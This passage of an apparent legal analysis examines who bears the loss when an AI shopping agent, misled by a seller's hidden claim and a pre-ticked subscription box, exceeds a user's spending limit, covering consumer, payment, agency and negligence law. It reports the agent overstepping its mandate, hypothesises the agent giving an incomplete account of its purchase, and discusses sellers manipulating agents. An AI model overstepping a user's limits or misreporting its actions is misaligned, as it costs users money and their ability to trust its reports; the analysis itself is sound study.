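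The right to go to small claims court is valuable for a claim this small. The American terms ban class actions, and if 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50. New users can opt out of arbitration, but only within 30 days of opening an account. For someone who signed up on the day of the filter purchase, that deadline would have passed long before they noticed the plan.

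### Terms a court might refuse to enforce

Under EU and British law, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Consumers can't negotiate standard terms, and Pandit (2026) notes research showing that they don't read them either, because the terms are long and confusing.

The term that makes users responsible for transactions is the most open to challenge. It is reasonable between users and sellers, since users should pay for orders the agent places correctly. If it also excused the developer when its agent ignored instructions, it would cancel the developer's promise to use reasonable skill and care. OpenAI could argue for that reading because its Service terms take priority over the general contract where the two conflict. A European court would probably reject it, since courts there must read an ambiguous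 consumer term in the consumer's favour.

A court could also refuse to apply the term. CMS thinks a blanket exclusion of a developer's liability would be unfair and unenforceable under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, and that narrower limits must be fair and transparent. The European terms reduce the risk of such a ruling by leaving consumers' statutory rights intact. Their liability clause wouldn't block the filter claim even if a court applied it, because an unwanted purchase is a foreseeable result of a faulty shopping agent.

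American courts are more tolerant. A California court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning unfair both in how the company imposed it and in its effect, but a $100 cap is hard to attack on that ground when the loss is $87. The ban on class actions would probably stand, because in 2011 the US Supreme Court overrode a California rule against class-action waivers in a case about roughly $30 of sales tax. California doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful wrongdoing, but the filter developer was at worst careless.

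### How much resistance a user can expect

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive sets a minimum quality for software and online services that the contract can't remove. The service must match its description and have the qualities, including security, that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect given the developer's public statements about it. The directive also covers many free services if the user provides personal data that the developer uses for more than supplying the service.

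A user's reasonable expectations depend on how hard a failure was to prevent, as well as on how other agents perform. A developer could argue that being fooled is normal because sellers sometimes fool every agent on the market. But if that argument were enough, a whole industry could lower the standard by selling equally weak products. In the filter order, some failures were much harder to prevent than others.

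Exceeding the spending limit is the least excusable failure. The developer can compare the $63 total with the $40 limit in ordinary code outside the model, where text on a seller's page can't influence the result. Users can therefore expect a limit to hold almost every time, whatever the seller does. The developer might reply that the limit applied only to the filter, which cost $34. A limit typed into a chat could be read that way, but not one entered in a field for the maximum order total. That reading also doesn't explain the subscription, which the user had ruled out.

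Pre-ticked boxes are a well-known trick, and an agent told to refuse subscriptions should check for them before it pays. An occasional miss may still be consistent with reasonable quality, since agents in published tests also sometimes overlooked unwanted extras. But in the invented rerun, the agent failed 42% of the time on the page with only the box, which is too often to count as reasonable quality.

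Users should expect less of the agent in spotting the hidden line, because no developer can promise that its agent will recognise every false product claim, and a human assistant might have believed this one too. The agent's mistake was going ahead without asking the user. If the filter really had been useless without a plan, the agent could not have followed all of the user's instructions, and a competent assistant would have asked which one mattered more. A user can expect an agent to do the same even when it cannot detect the lie.

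In the rerun, the agent also bought the plan twice in 50 runs on the page with neither manipulative feature. The developer can't blame the seller for those purchases, which suggest that the agent didn't reliably enforce the mandate even without manipulation.

A general warning that agents make mistakes does little to lower the EU standard. To lower it, the developer must tell the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short of what they could normally expect, and the consumer must accept this expressly and separately. A warning such as "this agent may exceed your spending limit", with its own box to tick, might meet that condition, but it would put off customers. If a fault in a continuing service appears during the contract, the directive also requires the developer to prove that the service met the standard.

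The directive's remedies are less helpful. The user can have the agent fixed, pay less for it or, if the fault is serious enough, end the contract. None of these returns the $87, because the directive leaves compensation to national law. German law, for example, adds a right to damages unless the developer proves that it wasn't at fault, which would be difficult if it had left out a simple check on order totals.

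In Britain, the outcome may depend on whether a court classifies the agent as digital content or a service. Under the Consumer Rights Act, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, so an agent that regularly broke its limits would fail that standard however careful the developer had been. If the agent is a service, the developer only has to use reasonable care and skill. An agent that runs on the developer's servers and carries out tasks could fit either description. The missing check on the total would probably breach both standards, but relying on the hidden line might breach neither.

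American users have no comparable statute for hosted software. Implied promises of quality come mainly with goods, and sellers can normally exclude them with the words "as is". A specific promise is harder to disclaim, so the user's best contract argument would be that the developer offered a spending limit as a feature and it didn't work.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

To win in negligence, the user must show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss. The user can easily argue carelessness, since manipulative pages are a known risk and the developer could have added the check cheaply. The harder problem is that the user lost only money, without any injury or property damage, and courts in the United States and Britain generally don't compensate purely financial loss in negligence. They hold back partly because such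 losses can spread almost without limit, and partly because people can divide these risks by contract.

The second reason matters most when the user already has a contract with the developer. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court rejected a borrower's negligence claim over how a bank handled his request to change his mortgage, because the claim arose from the mortgage contract. A Californian user suing the developer for negligence would probably face the same obstacle and have to rely on the developer's terms.

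English law makes an exception where one party takes on responsibility for a task and the other relies on it. The exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which an advertising agency lost money after a bank carelessly vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords held that a bank could owe a duty of care in such a case, but the agency's claim failed because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A developer that accepts instructions and spends the user's money has arguably taken on responsibility for following them. It could rely on its own disclaimers, but against a consumer they would have to be fair. French law generally allows claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, while the main German provision on negligence protects people and property but not money as such.

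Negligence would be most useful against a company that has no contract with the user, such as the maker of a model that the developer rents. But the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss is strictest there, since the model's maker has usually promised the user nothing. The model's maker also wasn't the one that left out the check on the total.

### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada awarded compensation for purely financial loss caused by an AI system. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While booking flights, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

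Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline had to take reasonable care that the information there was accurate. Customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

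The airline was answering for information it gave its own customer about its own fares. A shopping agent instead carries its user's instructions to a seller, and the false claim about the filter came from the seller. Moffatt had also read the chatbot's answer and relied on it, whereas the filter user may have read nothing from the agent before it paid. The cases are more alike if the agent afterwards told the user it had bought a filter for $34 and didn't mention the plan. The user could then claim the $58 charged on days 30 and 60, arguing that a report from the developer's own product stopped them from cancelling in time.

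The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but part of its reasoning could help in disputes over agents. Air Canada was best placed to prove what the reduced fare would have been but provided no evidence, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would have hurt the airline's case. A developer that withholds the logs of a disputed order should expect the same treatment. However, Air Canada also tried to rely on contract terms without producing them, a mistake that few developers are likely to repeat.

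### The British regulator's position

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It says the business should train and test the agent, have people check its work, and act quickly when it goes wrong.

Most of the guidance concerns agents that a business uses to deal with its own customers, for example to answer questions or process refunds. It therefore applies directly when a seller's agent takes over the basket, as Walmart's does inside Gemini. If that agent added the filter plan, the seller would be responsible whether or not anyone had fooled the user's agent.

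One of the CMA's examples is closer to a user's agent. A business offers a deal comparison service in which an AI agent asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results should fit each customer's criteria, and the business should correct the agent quickly if it repeatedly gets them wrong. A shopping agent does the same work and then pays. Its developer is also a business, and its users are the customers, so there seems to be little reason for the principle to stop applying when the agent makes a purchase. If a human employee of a shopping service bought a subscription the customer had forbidden, the service would have to answer for it, even if a seller had lied to the employee.

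However, the guidance doesn't cover that kind of deception or settle who finally bears the loss. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and says an agent that steers consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be acting unlawfully. Both points concern agents that pursue their own commercial goals. Downes's article for the British consumer group Which?, *I'm a consumer rights expert*, finds it unclear who is responsible when an AI agent sends someone to a fraudulent retailer or misrepresents a product.

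British law does cover a developer whose agent passes a lie on to the user. According to CMS, a developer may be involved in a misleading practice if its agent misreads a retailer's information or the consumer's instructions and the error changes what the average consumer buys. If the agent had told the filter user that the plan was necessary and asked for approval, the user could have complained about both the seller and the developer.

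### Why product liability rarely covers a bad purchase

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server, and it doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. An agent placed on the market before that date normally stays under the 1985 rules, though a later update that changes it substantially may bring it under the new ones.

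Software can injure people or destroy property, for instance when it controls a car or a medical device, so it made little sense to exempt it from rules about dangerous products. But liability without fault is a heavy burden, and the directive limits it to death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the user didn't keep for professional purposes. Purely financial loss doesn't count. Disappointing purchases remain a matter for contract law, which uses the price and the promises to define what the buyer was entitled to.

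The filter user therefore can't recover the $87 this way, even if an agent that ignores spending limits is plainly defective. The result could differ if a command on the page had made the agent delete the user's family photographs, because destroyed personal data is a listed harm and a lack of protection against such commands could make the agent defective. The developer would be no less liable to the user because the seller planted the command, although it could try to recover the money from the seller. British product liability law likewise covers injury and damage to property but not a bad bargain, and American courts generally make the same distinction.

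### Claims about safety and independence

A developer that exaggerates what its agent can do may break consumer law before the agent buys anything. A person reads the advertisement and decides to delegate, so the problem of the missing human reader doesn't arise. The CMA tells businesses not to overstate what AI can do. In the United States, the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had marketed a chatbot as a robot lawyer. The agency alleged that the company hadn't tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalised the order in 2025. By the same standard, a developer needs good test results before it advertises that sellers can't trick its agent.

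Whether a developer answers for a claim about its agent depends largely on how specific the claim is. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the phrase "a new bar for secure payments by agents" is probably too vague to be false. The statement that every purchase requires a security check is specific, and anyone can test it. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that users review the items, see the total, choose a card and approve the payment with a check such as a fingerprint. This protects them against a thief using the card and lets them notice a wrong total, but it doesn't stop a page from misleading the agent about which product to choose. A developer that described such checks as protection against manipulation would therefore be misleading its users.

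A filter user who approved $63 on such a screen would have a weaker claim against the developer, unless the screen left out that $29 of it would recur. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Each approval step that a developer removes makes it harder to blame the user.

A developer may also answer for hiding payments from sellers or falsely claiming to be independent. CMS describes a consumer who buys a product without knowing that the seller paid the agent to promote it. The EU blacklist already prohibits search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, and a raised commission can count as such a payment. An agent that searches and then picks one product arguably produces a search result with one entry. The filter developer would not break these rules if it earned the same rate from every seller and never claimed to be independent. If it advertised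 that its agent "works only for you", the claim would be misleading because the commission gives the developer a stake in the sale.

For any of these claims, the user must connect the advertisement to the loss. A user who chose the agent because its developer promised firm spending limits can do that easily, but one who never saw the advertisement may have to leave the matter to a regulator.

### Commission and the duties of a legal agent

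A legal agent must follow the principal's instructions and act loyally. Under American and English law, it may not take a commission from the other side unless the principal knows the important facts and agrees. Software can't owe these duties, but the company behind it might. Bristows asks whether something like an agency agreement exists between the consumer and the AI agent's developer, and notes that the CMA's guidance doesn't address this.

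There is a good case for treating the developer as the user's legal agent. The developer accepts instructions, chooses among sellers and spends the user's money, and OpenAI describes dots as acting on the user's behalf. The main argument against this succeeded for Perplexity in the Ninth Circuit, which treated the agent as the user's tool. A company that supplies a tool doesn't become the legal agent of everyone who uses it. But the court was interpreting a hacking statute, and a developer that takes a commission on its users' purchases is unlike most toolmakers.

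The UK Supreme Court's 2025 decision on car finance shows how reluctant judges can be to find a duty of loyalty. Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers while taking commissions from the lenders. The court held that the dealers owed the customers no such duty, because they were obviously pursuing their own interest in selling cars and had never undertaken to put it aside. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was so large, at 55% of the total cost of his credit. An independent shopping agent has no goods of its own to sell, and users choose it to look after their interests in the purchase. A court could distinguish the cases on that basis, but would be less likely to do so for an agent that a retailer offers inside its own shop.

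Even a successful loyalty claim might recover little. A legal agent who takes a secret commission usually has to hand it over, and the principal doesn't have to prove any loss. At an assumed rate of 5%, the filter developer would owe $6.05 on the $121 the user paid. To recover the $87 for disloyalty, the user would have to show that the commission influenced how the agent behaved. The user would have strong evidence if the developer had tested a check on order totals internally and dropped it because it reduced completed sales. Disclosure could defeat the claim, though a line in terms that nobody reads is weak proof that the user agreed to the conflict.

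The duty to follow instructions is more useful to this user. A human buyer who took out a subscription that the principal had forbidden would have to repay the loss, whether or not anyone had paid them a commission. If the developer counts as a legal agent, the user can claim whatever part of the $87 the seller hasn't refunded, simply because the order went beyond the mandate. The developer couldn't use the seller's lie as a defence, because the instruction to refuse subscriptions made no exception for filters that seemed to need one.

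## Getting the money back through the bank or card network

Few people will sue over $87, so most users will ask the bank that issued their card to reverse the payment. The bank will mainly ask whether the user authorised the payment, and it doesn't have to decide whether the listing was manipulative. Payment law's tests for authorisation are separate from the rules on whether the order binds the user.

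### Debit cards in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers payments from a bank account, including debit card payments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

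The exclusion applies even if that person disobeys instructions. Under the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these rules, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable when that person exceeds the agreed limits, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Someone who lends a brother a debit card for a $40 filter therefore can't recover the money from the bank if the brother spends $63.

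It is less clear how the rule applies to software, but the user loses on either of two readings. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one. The exclusion covers only persons, and an unauthorised transfer has to come from a person other than the consumer. If the agent is just the user's tool, the user made the payment, so it wasn't unauthorised. If the developer made it, the exclusion applies, because the developer is an organisation to which the user gave access.

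Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reaches the same result and considers the point largely settled. In *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), however, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, treats it as an open question whether connecting an agent to an account counts as providing an access device. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives an example close to the filter case. An agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and the paper concludes that under current interpretation the payment may well count as authorised.

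The user's best way around this is to argue that the seller obtained a means of payment by lying to the agent, then used it to charge the account. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a third party made it with login details obtained through fraud. The bank would reply that the lie led the agent to buy something, not to give away access. That reply is strong for the payment on day 1 but somewhat weaker for those on days 30 and 60, when the seller started each payment itself.

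Those two payments must also meet a separate condition in Regulation E, which allows recurring payments from an account only if the consumer has authorised them in writing, with a signature or equivalent, and has received a copy. A box that the seller ticked on a page the user never saw hardly qualifies. Consumers have a year to sue a business that breaks this rule, and an individual can claim between $100 and $1,000 on top of any actual loss. Debit card users can therefore bring their own federal claim over the recurring charges, which ROSCA doesn't let them do.

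### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card networks voluntarily waive even that. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. The filter user's obstacle is apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot its fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company responsible, because giving someone a card makes that person look authorised to any seller.

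The filter user has a better argument than the company in that case had, because the filter seller lied to make the sale and the fuel sellers were honest. A user whose agent overspent at an honest shop probably has no better argument than the company did.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute a "billing error", which includes a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The payment doesn't have to be unauthorised, and Goodwin thinks this rule gives users more room to back out of an agent's purchase. The rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods the user has accepted. The filter user can plausibly say that they never accepted the plan's filters if the boxes are unopened, but not if they have installed one of the filters. The bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter.

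In practice, the seller bears the loss when the cardholder wins a dispute. Goodwin warns that users who merely dislike what an agent chose have an incentive to describe the purchase as a failed delivery, and that a seller with too many disputes can lose its payment processor. This is a fair concern for honest sellers, and a reason for banks to ask what the user told the agent to buy.

American cardholders can also refuse to pay a card bill because of a complaint against the seller. This right normally covers only purchases above $50 made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, and only the part of the bill they haven't yet paid. The plan costs $29 a month, which is below the $50 threshold.

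### Consent in the European Union and Britain

European payment law treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank, and British regulations from 2017 use the same test. If the payer did not consent, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the payer of fraud. A payer who acts fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose much of this protection.

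There is no exclusion for people the payer gave access to, so the outcome depends on what the payer consented to. The filter user can say they consented to one payment of up to $40. The bank can answer that it received a properly authenticated request for $63 and did not know of any limit. The user's argument is much stronger if the limit was part of the permission registered with the bank or card network than if it existed only in a chat with the agent.

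European rules also require strong customer authentication for many online payments, such as a fingerprint plus a registered phone. The payer must know the amount and the payee, which is difficult when an agent will choose both later. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons suggests that the consumer could authenticate once and the agent could then use a token for later payments. Downes writes that a requirement for active consent at the point of sale has largely kept fully autonomous agents out of Britain. But in July 2026 Visa (2026) announced live purchases by agents across Europe, within limits set by cardholders.

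Reform of the EU rules will probably not settle what counts as consent through an agent. In November 2025, negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new payment services directive and regulation. The regulation has a transition period of more than a year, so the 2015 directive still governs a purchase like the filter user's. One change would require banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but the filter seller did not pose as a bank.

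Another part of the reform could matter more for subscriptions. At present, a consumer can get back an authorised payment started by a merchant only if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect. A subscription with a fixed price of $29 a month would normally fail that test. The Commission's 2023 proposal would have given consumers an unconditional right to a refund for eight weeks after such a payment. If the final rules keep that right, a user in the filter case could recover the payments from days 30 and 60 without proving anything about the agent.

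The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation* asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow found no government response by mid-November.

### Section 75 and its price threshold

Section 75 of the UK Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The user doesn't have to show that the payment was unauthorised. The section would cover a false claim that a filter needs a subscription if a court accepted that a lie told to an agent misled its user.

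But the item must have a cash price of more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A $34 filter is far below the minimum. The limits apply to the price the seller attached to a single item, not to a year of payments for the plan, which would total $348 (well over £100). If the seller advertised a monthly price with no minimum term, that price was $29. The user would have a better argument if the seller had sold a 12-month plan for a stated total.

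Section 75, which covers more expensive purchases, depends on a link between the card company and the seller. An intermediary that takes the payment and buys the goods itself can break that link. The link is less likely to break under the checkout Stripe describes, in which the seller takes the payment directly. Downes considers it unclear whether section 75 and chargebacks cover purchases made inside an AI platform at all.

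### How a chargeback runs

A chargeback reverses a debit or credit card payment under the card network's own rules. The user complains to the bank that issued the card, which chooses a dispute reason and sends the claim through the network to the seller's bank. The seller's bank normally takes the money from the seller, who can accept the chargeback or send evidence that the charge was valid. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides and charges the loser a fee. The result doesn't settle what the user owes under the contract, so a seller that loses can still sue the user for the price.

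Choosing the right reason matters because each one requires different evidence. Visa and Mastercard use different names for them, but the main options for the filter plan are similar:

| Dispute reason | Fit with the filter plan |
|---|---|
| Fraud, where the cardholder denies making the purchase | Poor, because the user connected the agent to the card |
| Goods not as described, or misleading terms of sale | Good, if the user has a copy of the false line or the page didn't make the further charges clear |
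| Cancelled recurring payment | Good for any charge after the user cancels, but not for earlier ones |
| Wrong amount | Poor, because the seller charged the total that the agent accepted |

Visa has made the fraud reason harder to use. The 24 October 2026 edition of its rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants. Visa uses that term for a company that lets users place orders through agents. The rules also require the provider to follow only the criteria the cardholder set and to get consent for repeated purchases. The filter developer would have broken both duties. Visa can disqualify a provider, but the rules give users no new way to dispute an order.

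The responsibility provision should not protect the filter seller. It makes the user answerable for the developer's conduct, but a complaint about misleading terms is about the seller's conduct. A user should therefore avoid telling the bank only that "my AI did it", because the bank may then file the complaint as fraud. A complaint that the agent simply chose badly is harder to fit into any category. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* points out that none of Visa's published evidence categories concerns whether the purchase matched what the user intended.

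### What the new payment systems record

Several companies are building systems that record what a user allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures, which show whether anyone has changed a record since the user approved it. FBT Gibbons describes an Intent Mandate, which records the user's conditions, and a Cart Mandate, which records the basket. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. A newer version supports purchases made while the user is absent.

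Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives the seller signed proof that the network has approved the agent. It also links the agent to a known customer and protects the payment details. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a separate check of each purchase against the user's limits, such as a $100 maximum for shoes. Visa's October rules also require the provider to keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

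Mastercard's system issues a token that ties a particular agent to a customer's account and permissions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity, the instruction and the resulting action. The record can be shared so that each company sees only the parts it needs. Chargeflow reports that Mastercard's published principles for agent payments don't cover liability or disputes.

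The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe records less about what the user wanted. Its payment token proves what the agent was allowed to pay at checkout but not what the user originally asked for. OpenAI has also scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT and now directs many purchases to merchants' own apps, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. A user might then need to get the record of the instruction from OpenAI and the record of the basket from the seller.

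### What a mandate record proves

If the filter user had set a limit of $70 and said nothing about subscriptions, the signed mandate would match the $63 basket and the record would support the seller. The record would not show the hidden line, because a signature proves only that nobody altered the instruction, not that the agent had accurate information when it followed it. FBT Gibbons says AP2's signatures counter prompt injections that alter an instruction on its way to the seller, but the filter page misled the agent about the product without altering the instruction.

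To show that the agent was tricked, the user would need a copy of what it read and, ideally, a rerun. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* adds that a fair decision requires evidence of how the agent interpreted its limits and why it chose one option over another, and that the dispute system doesn't yet collect this evidence.

In the actual filter case, the mandate authorizes $40 and no subscription, while the basket totals $63 and includes one. The mismatch proves that the agent exceeded its instructions, and the user doesn't have to explain why it did. This is strong evidence against the developer. It also helps in a credit card dispute if the seller received the mandate before taking payment, because that rules out apparent authority. In a debit card dispute under Regulation E, it may barely help, because consumers bear the loss when someone they gave access to the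 card exceeds the limits they set.

The record can also omit the subscription if the basket data doesn't identify the $29 as a recurring charge. A token for a single payment of $63 shouldn't allow further payments on days 30 and 60. If the seller collected them anyway, it must have had another permission or a stored card number, and the user should ask the bank which one the seller used.

### The banks' warning and what followed

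On 22 September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest, Bank of America, ING and Capital One warned that agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches. Their report found that consumers were unsure "who they will need to go to if things go wrong", according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks were particularly concerned about agents that type card details straight into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They proposed that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and be more open about how it makes decisions.

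The banks' concern about weaker protection is well founded, though they have an interest here, since their cards compete with newer payment methods and they handle the complaints. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, and FBT Gibbons notes that it has no chargebacks. A filter user whose agent paid that way would have to recover the money from the seller or the developer. An agent that switches to such a method to save its user a small fee may leave them without their best remedy.

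PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major American banks have since been detecting and deleting outside agents that act in customers' accounts. Changes to the rules have been smaller. Besides Visa's October edition, EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, published a draft framework for agent payments in September. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents by November, although the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked the CFPB in March to make sure people who use approved agents keep their right to have errors corrected.

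### Deadlines for the filter user

American deadlines usually run from the date the bank sends a statement, not from the payment. Suppose the bank sends statements on days 10, 40 and 70, each showing one of the $29 charges. If the user has 60 days to dispute each charge, the deadlines are days 70, 100 and 130. A complaint on day 75 is five days late for the first charge but in time for the other two. The bank could argue that all three are one error that first appeared on day 10, but the user has the better argument because each charge is a separate payment.

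A credit card user who misses the deadline can't use the billing error procedure for the first $29. The effect is milder for a debit card. The bank no longer has to investigate the first charge on the usual timetable, but it still can't make the user pay for an unauthorised transfer except as the liability rules allow. The penalty for reporting late applies to unauthorised transfers made after the 60 days end and before the user reports the problem, and no charge fell in that period, between day 70 and day 75. The user's difficulty with the first debit payment is therefore proving that it was unauthorised, not the date of the complaint.

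| Route | Deadlines for the charges on days 1, 30 and 60 | On day 75 |
|---|---|---|
| US billing error (credit card) | Days 70, 100 and 130 | Late for the first |
| US error procedure (debit card) | Days 70, 100 and 130 | Late for the first, but with the limited effect described above |
| Chargeback, with the usual 120 days from payment | Days 121, 150 and 180 | In time for all three |
| EU or British claim for an unauthorised payment | 13 months after each payment | In time for all three, if the user reports promptly after noticing |

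A chargeback is therefore the best route for the first $29, though banks don't always suggest it. The user should dispute only the $87 for the plan, because also disputing the $34 filter they asked for would make the rest of the complaint less believable. They should also stop using the plan's filters, since both American definitions of an unauthorised payment require that the user received no benefit.

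Regulation Z requires a credit card complaint to be in writing. For debit cards, a phone call is enough. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* notes that a third party can give notice for the consumer, so a developer that discovers the hidden line could alert the bank of every affected customer who agrees.

The next $29 is due on day 90. A debit card user can stop the payment by notifying the bank at least three business days ahead, or by day 85 if a weekend intervenes. A credit card user should cancel the plan with the seller and keep proof, so that any later charge can be disputed as a cancelled recurring payment. Either user should also disconnect the agent from the card and tell the bank, because under Regulation E they otherwise remain responsible for charges the agent makes.

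## Dividing the loss between the user and the businesses

A chargeback returns the user's money but doesn't settle who should finally bear the loss. If the bank refuses the chargeback, or if a business that has refunded the user tries to recover the money from another business, a court may have to compare how everyone behaved, including the user.

### When the user's own conduct counts

A user who gives a vague instruction should bear only the losses caused by its vagueness. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but books flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. If the user never mentioned the beach, the agent interpreted the request reasonably when it chose the hotel. The flights are the agent's error if the user gave the dates. Similarly, someone who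 asks only for "a vacuum filter" can't complain about paying $45 for a suitable one, but the agent has no reason to take out a subscription based on that request.

A user who lets an agent order alone with no spending limit takes a bigger risk. As in the law of mistake, the user plausibly accepts the risk of the agent's own errors, and so can't expect a refund for every overpriced purchase, but doesn't accept the risk of a seller's lies. The lack of a limit is also a weak reason to hold the user responsible if the developer never offered one.

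The strongest reason to assign the loss to a user is that they ignored a specific warning. Suppose the agent had told the filter user that the order added a $29-a-month subscription, and the user had approved it. The user would then be responsible for most of the loss, unless the same message repeated the seller's lie about the fit. A general warning that agents make mistakes counts for less because the user can't act on it.

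Failing to read bank statements, like failing to read a receipt, counts against the user only for the $58 charged on days 30 and 60. It's reasonable to expect people to glance at a monthly bank statement even if they delegate their shopping, though a small charge from an unfamiliar company is easy to miss.

### Comparative fault

In a negligence claim, courts usually deal with the user's carelessness through comparative fault. The court gives each party a percentage of the blame and reduces the user's compensation by the user's share. British courts do this too. American states differ on what happens when the user's share is large, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, explain. Some states refuse compensation to anyone who is at least half to blame, others only to someone who is mostly to blame. A few keep the old rule of contributory negligence,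 under which any fault defeats the claim. A user claiming $87 from a careless developer would recover these amounts:

| Rule | User 20% at fault | User 50% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $69.60 | $43.50 |
| No recovery from 50% | $69.60 | $0 |
| No recovery from 51% | $69.60 | $43.50 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

It would be fairer to apply the percentage only to charges the user could have avoided. If a court assigned the user a quarter of the blame for the later $58 for not reading the statements, the user would lose $14.50 and recover $72.50.

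Juries may blame users too readily. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, so participants had to reassign its share. They shifted blame to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the affected judgements, depending on the method of calculation. None of the scenarios involved shopping, and the victim and the user were different people. When a shopping agent makes a bad purchase, the user is also the victim, so blame shifted to either would reduce that person's claim.

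Comparative fault applies mainly to claims for damages. A European consumer who reclaims the payment for a pre-ticked extra is seeking a refund rather than damages, so carelessness shouldn't reduce the amount.

### Carelessness as an answer to a lie

In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), the House of Lords held that a victim's carelessness (contributory negligence) is no defence to fraudulent misrepresentation, as Law Gazette's *Banking law* reports. If an English court accepts that a seller's knowingly false statement to the agent was also a statement to the user, the seller must therefore repay the full loss, however lax the user's settings were.

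American law is less protective. In *Field v. Mans* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court counted the rules of 46 states as they stood in 1978. Five required the victim's reliance on a lie to be reasonable, five required only actual reliance, and 36 used an intermediate standard, usually called justifiable reliance. Under that standard, victims need to investigate only if a glance would reveal the truth or something has warned them of deception. But *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (Gergen, 2018) argues that American courts have turned "justifiable" into "reasonable". A fraudster can now escape liability by persuading a court that a reasonable person would not have believed the lie, which has the same effect as a defence of contributory negligence.

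The filter seller could use that argument by pointing to the $63 total, which should have alerted any agent with a $40 limit. The total was evidence that the order was too expensive, but not that the claim about the fit was false. It also isn't unreasonable for a user not to question a line they couldn't see.

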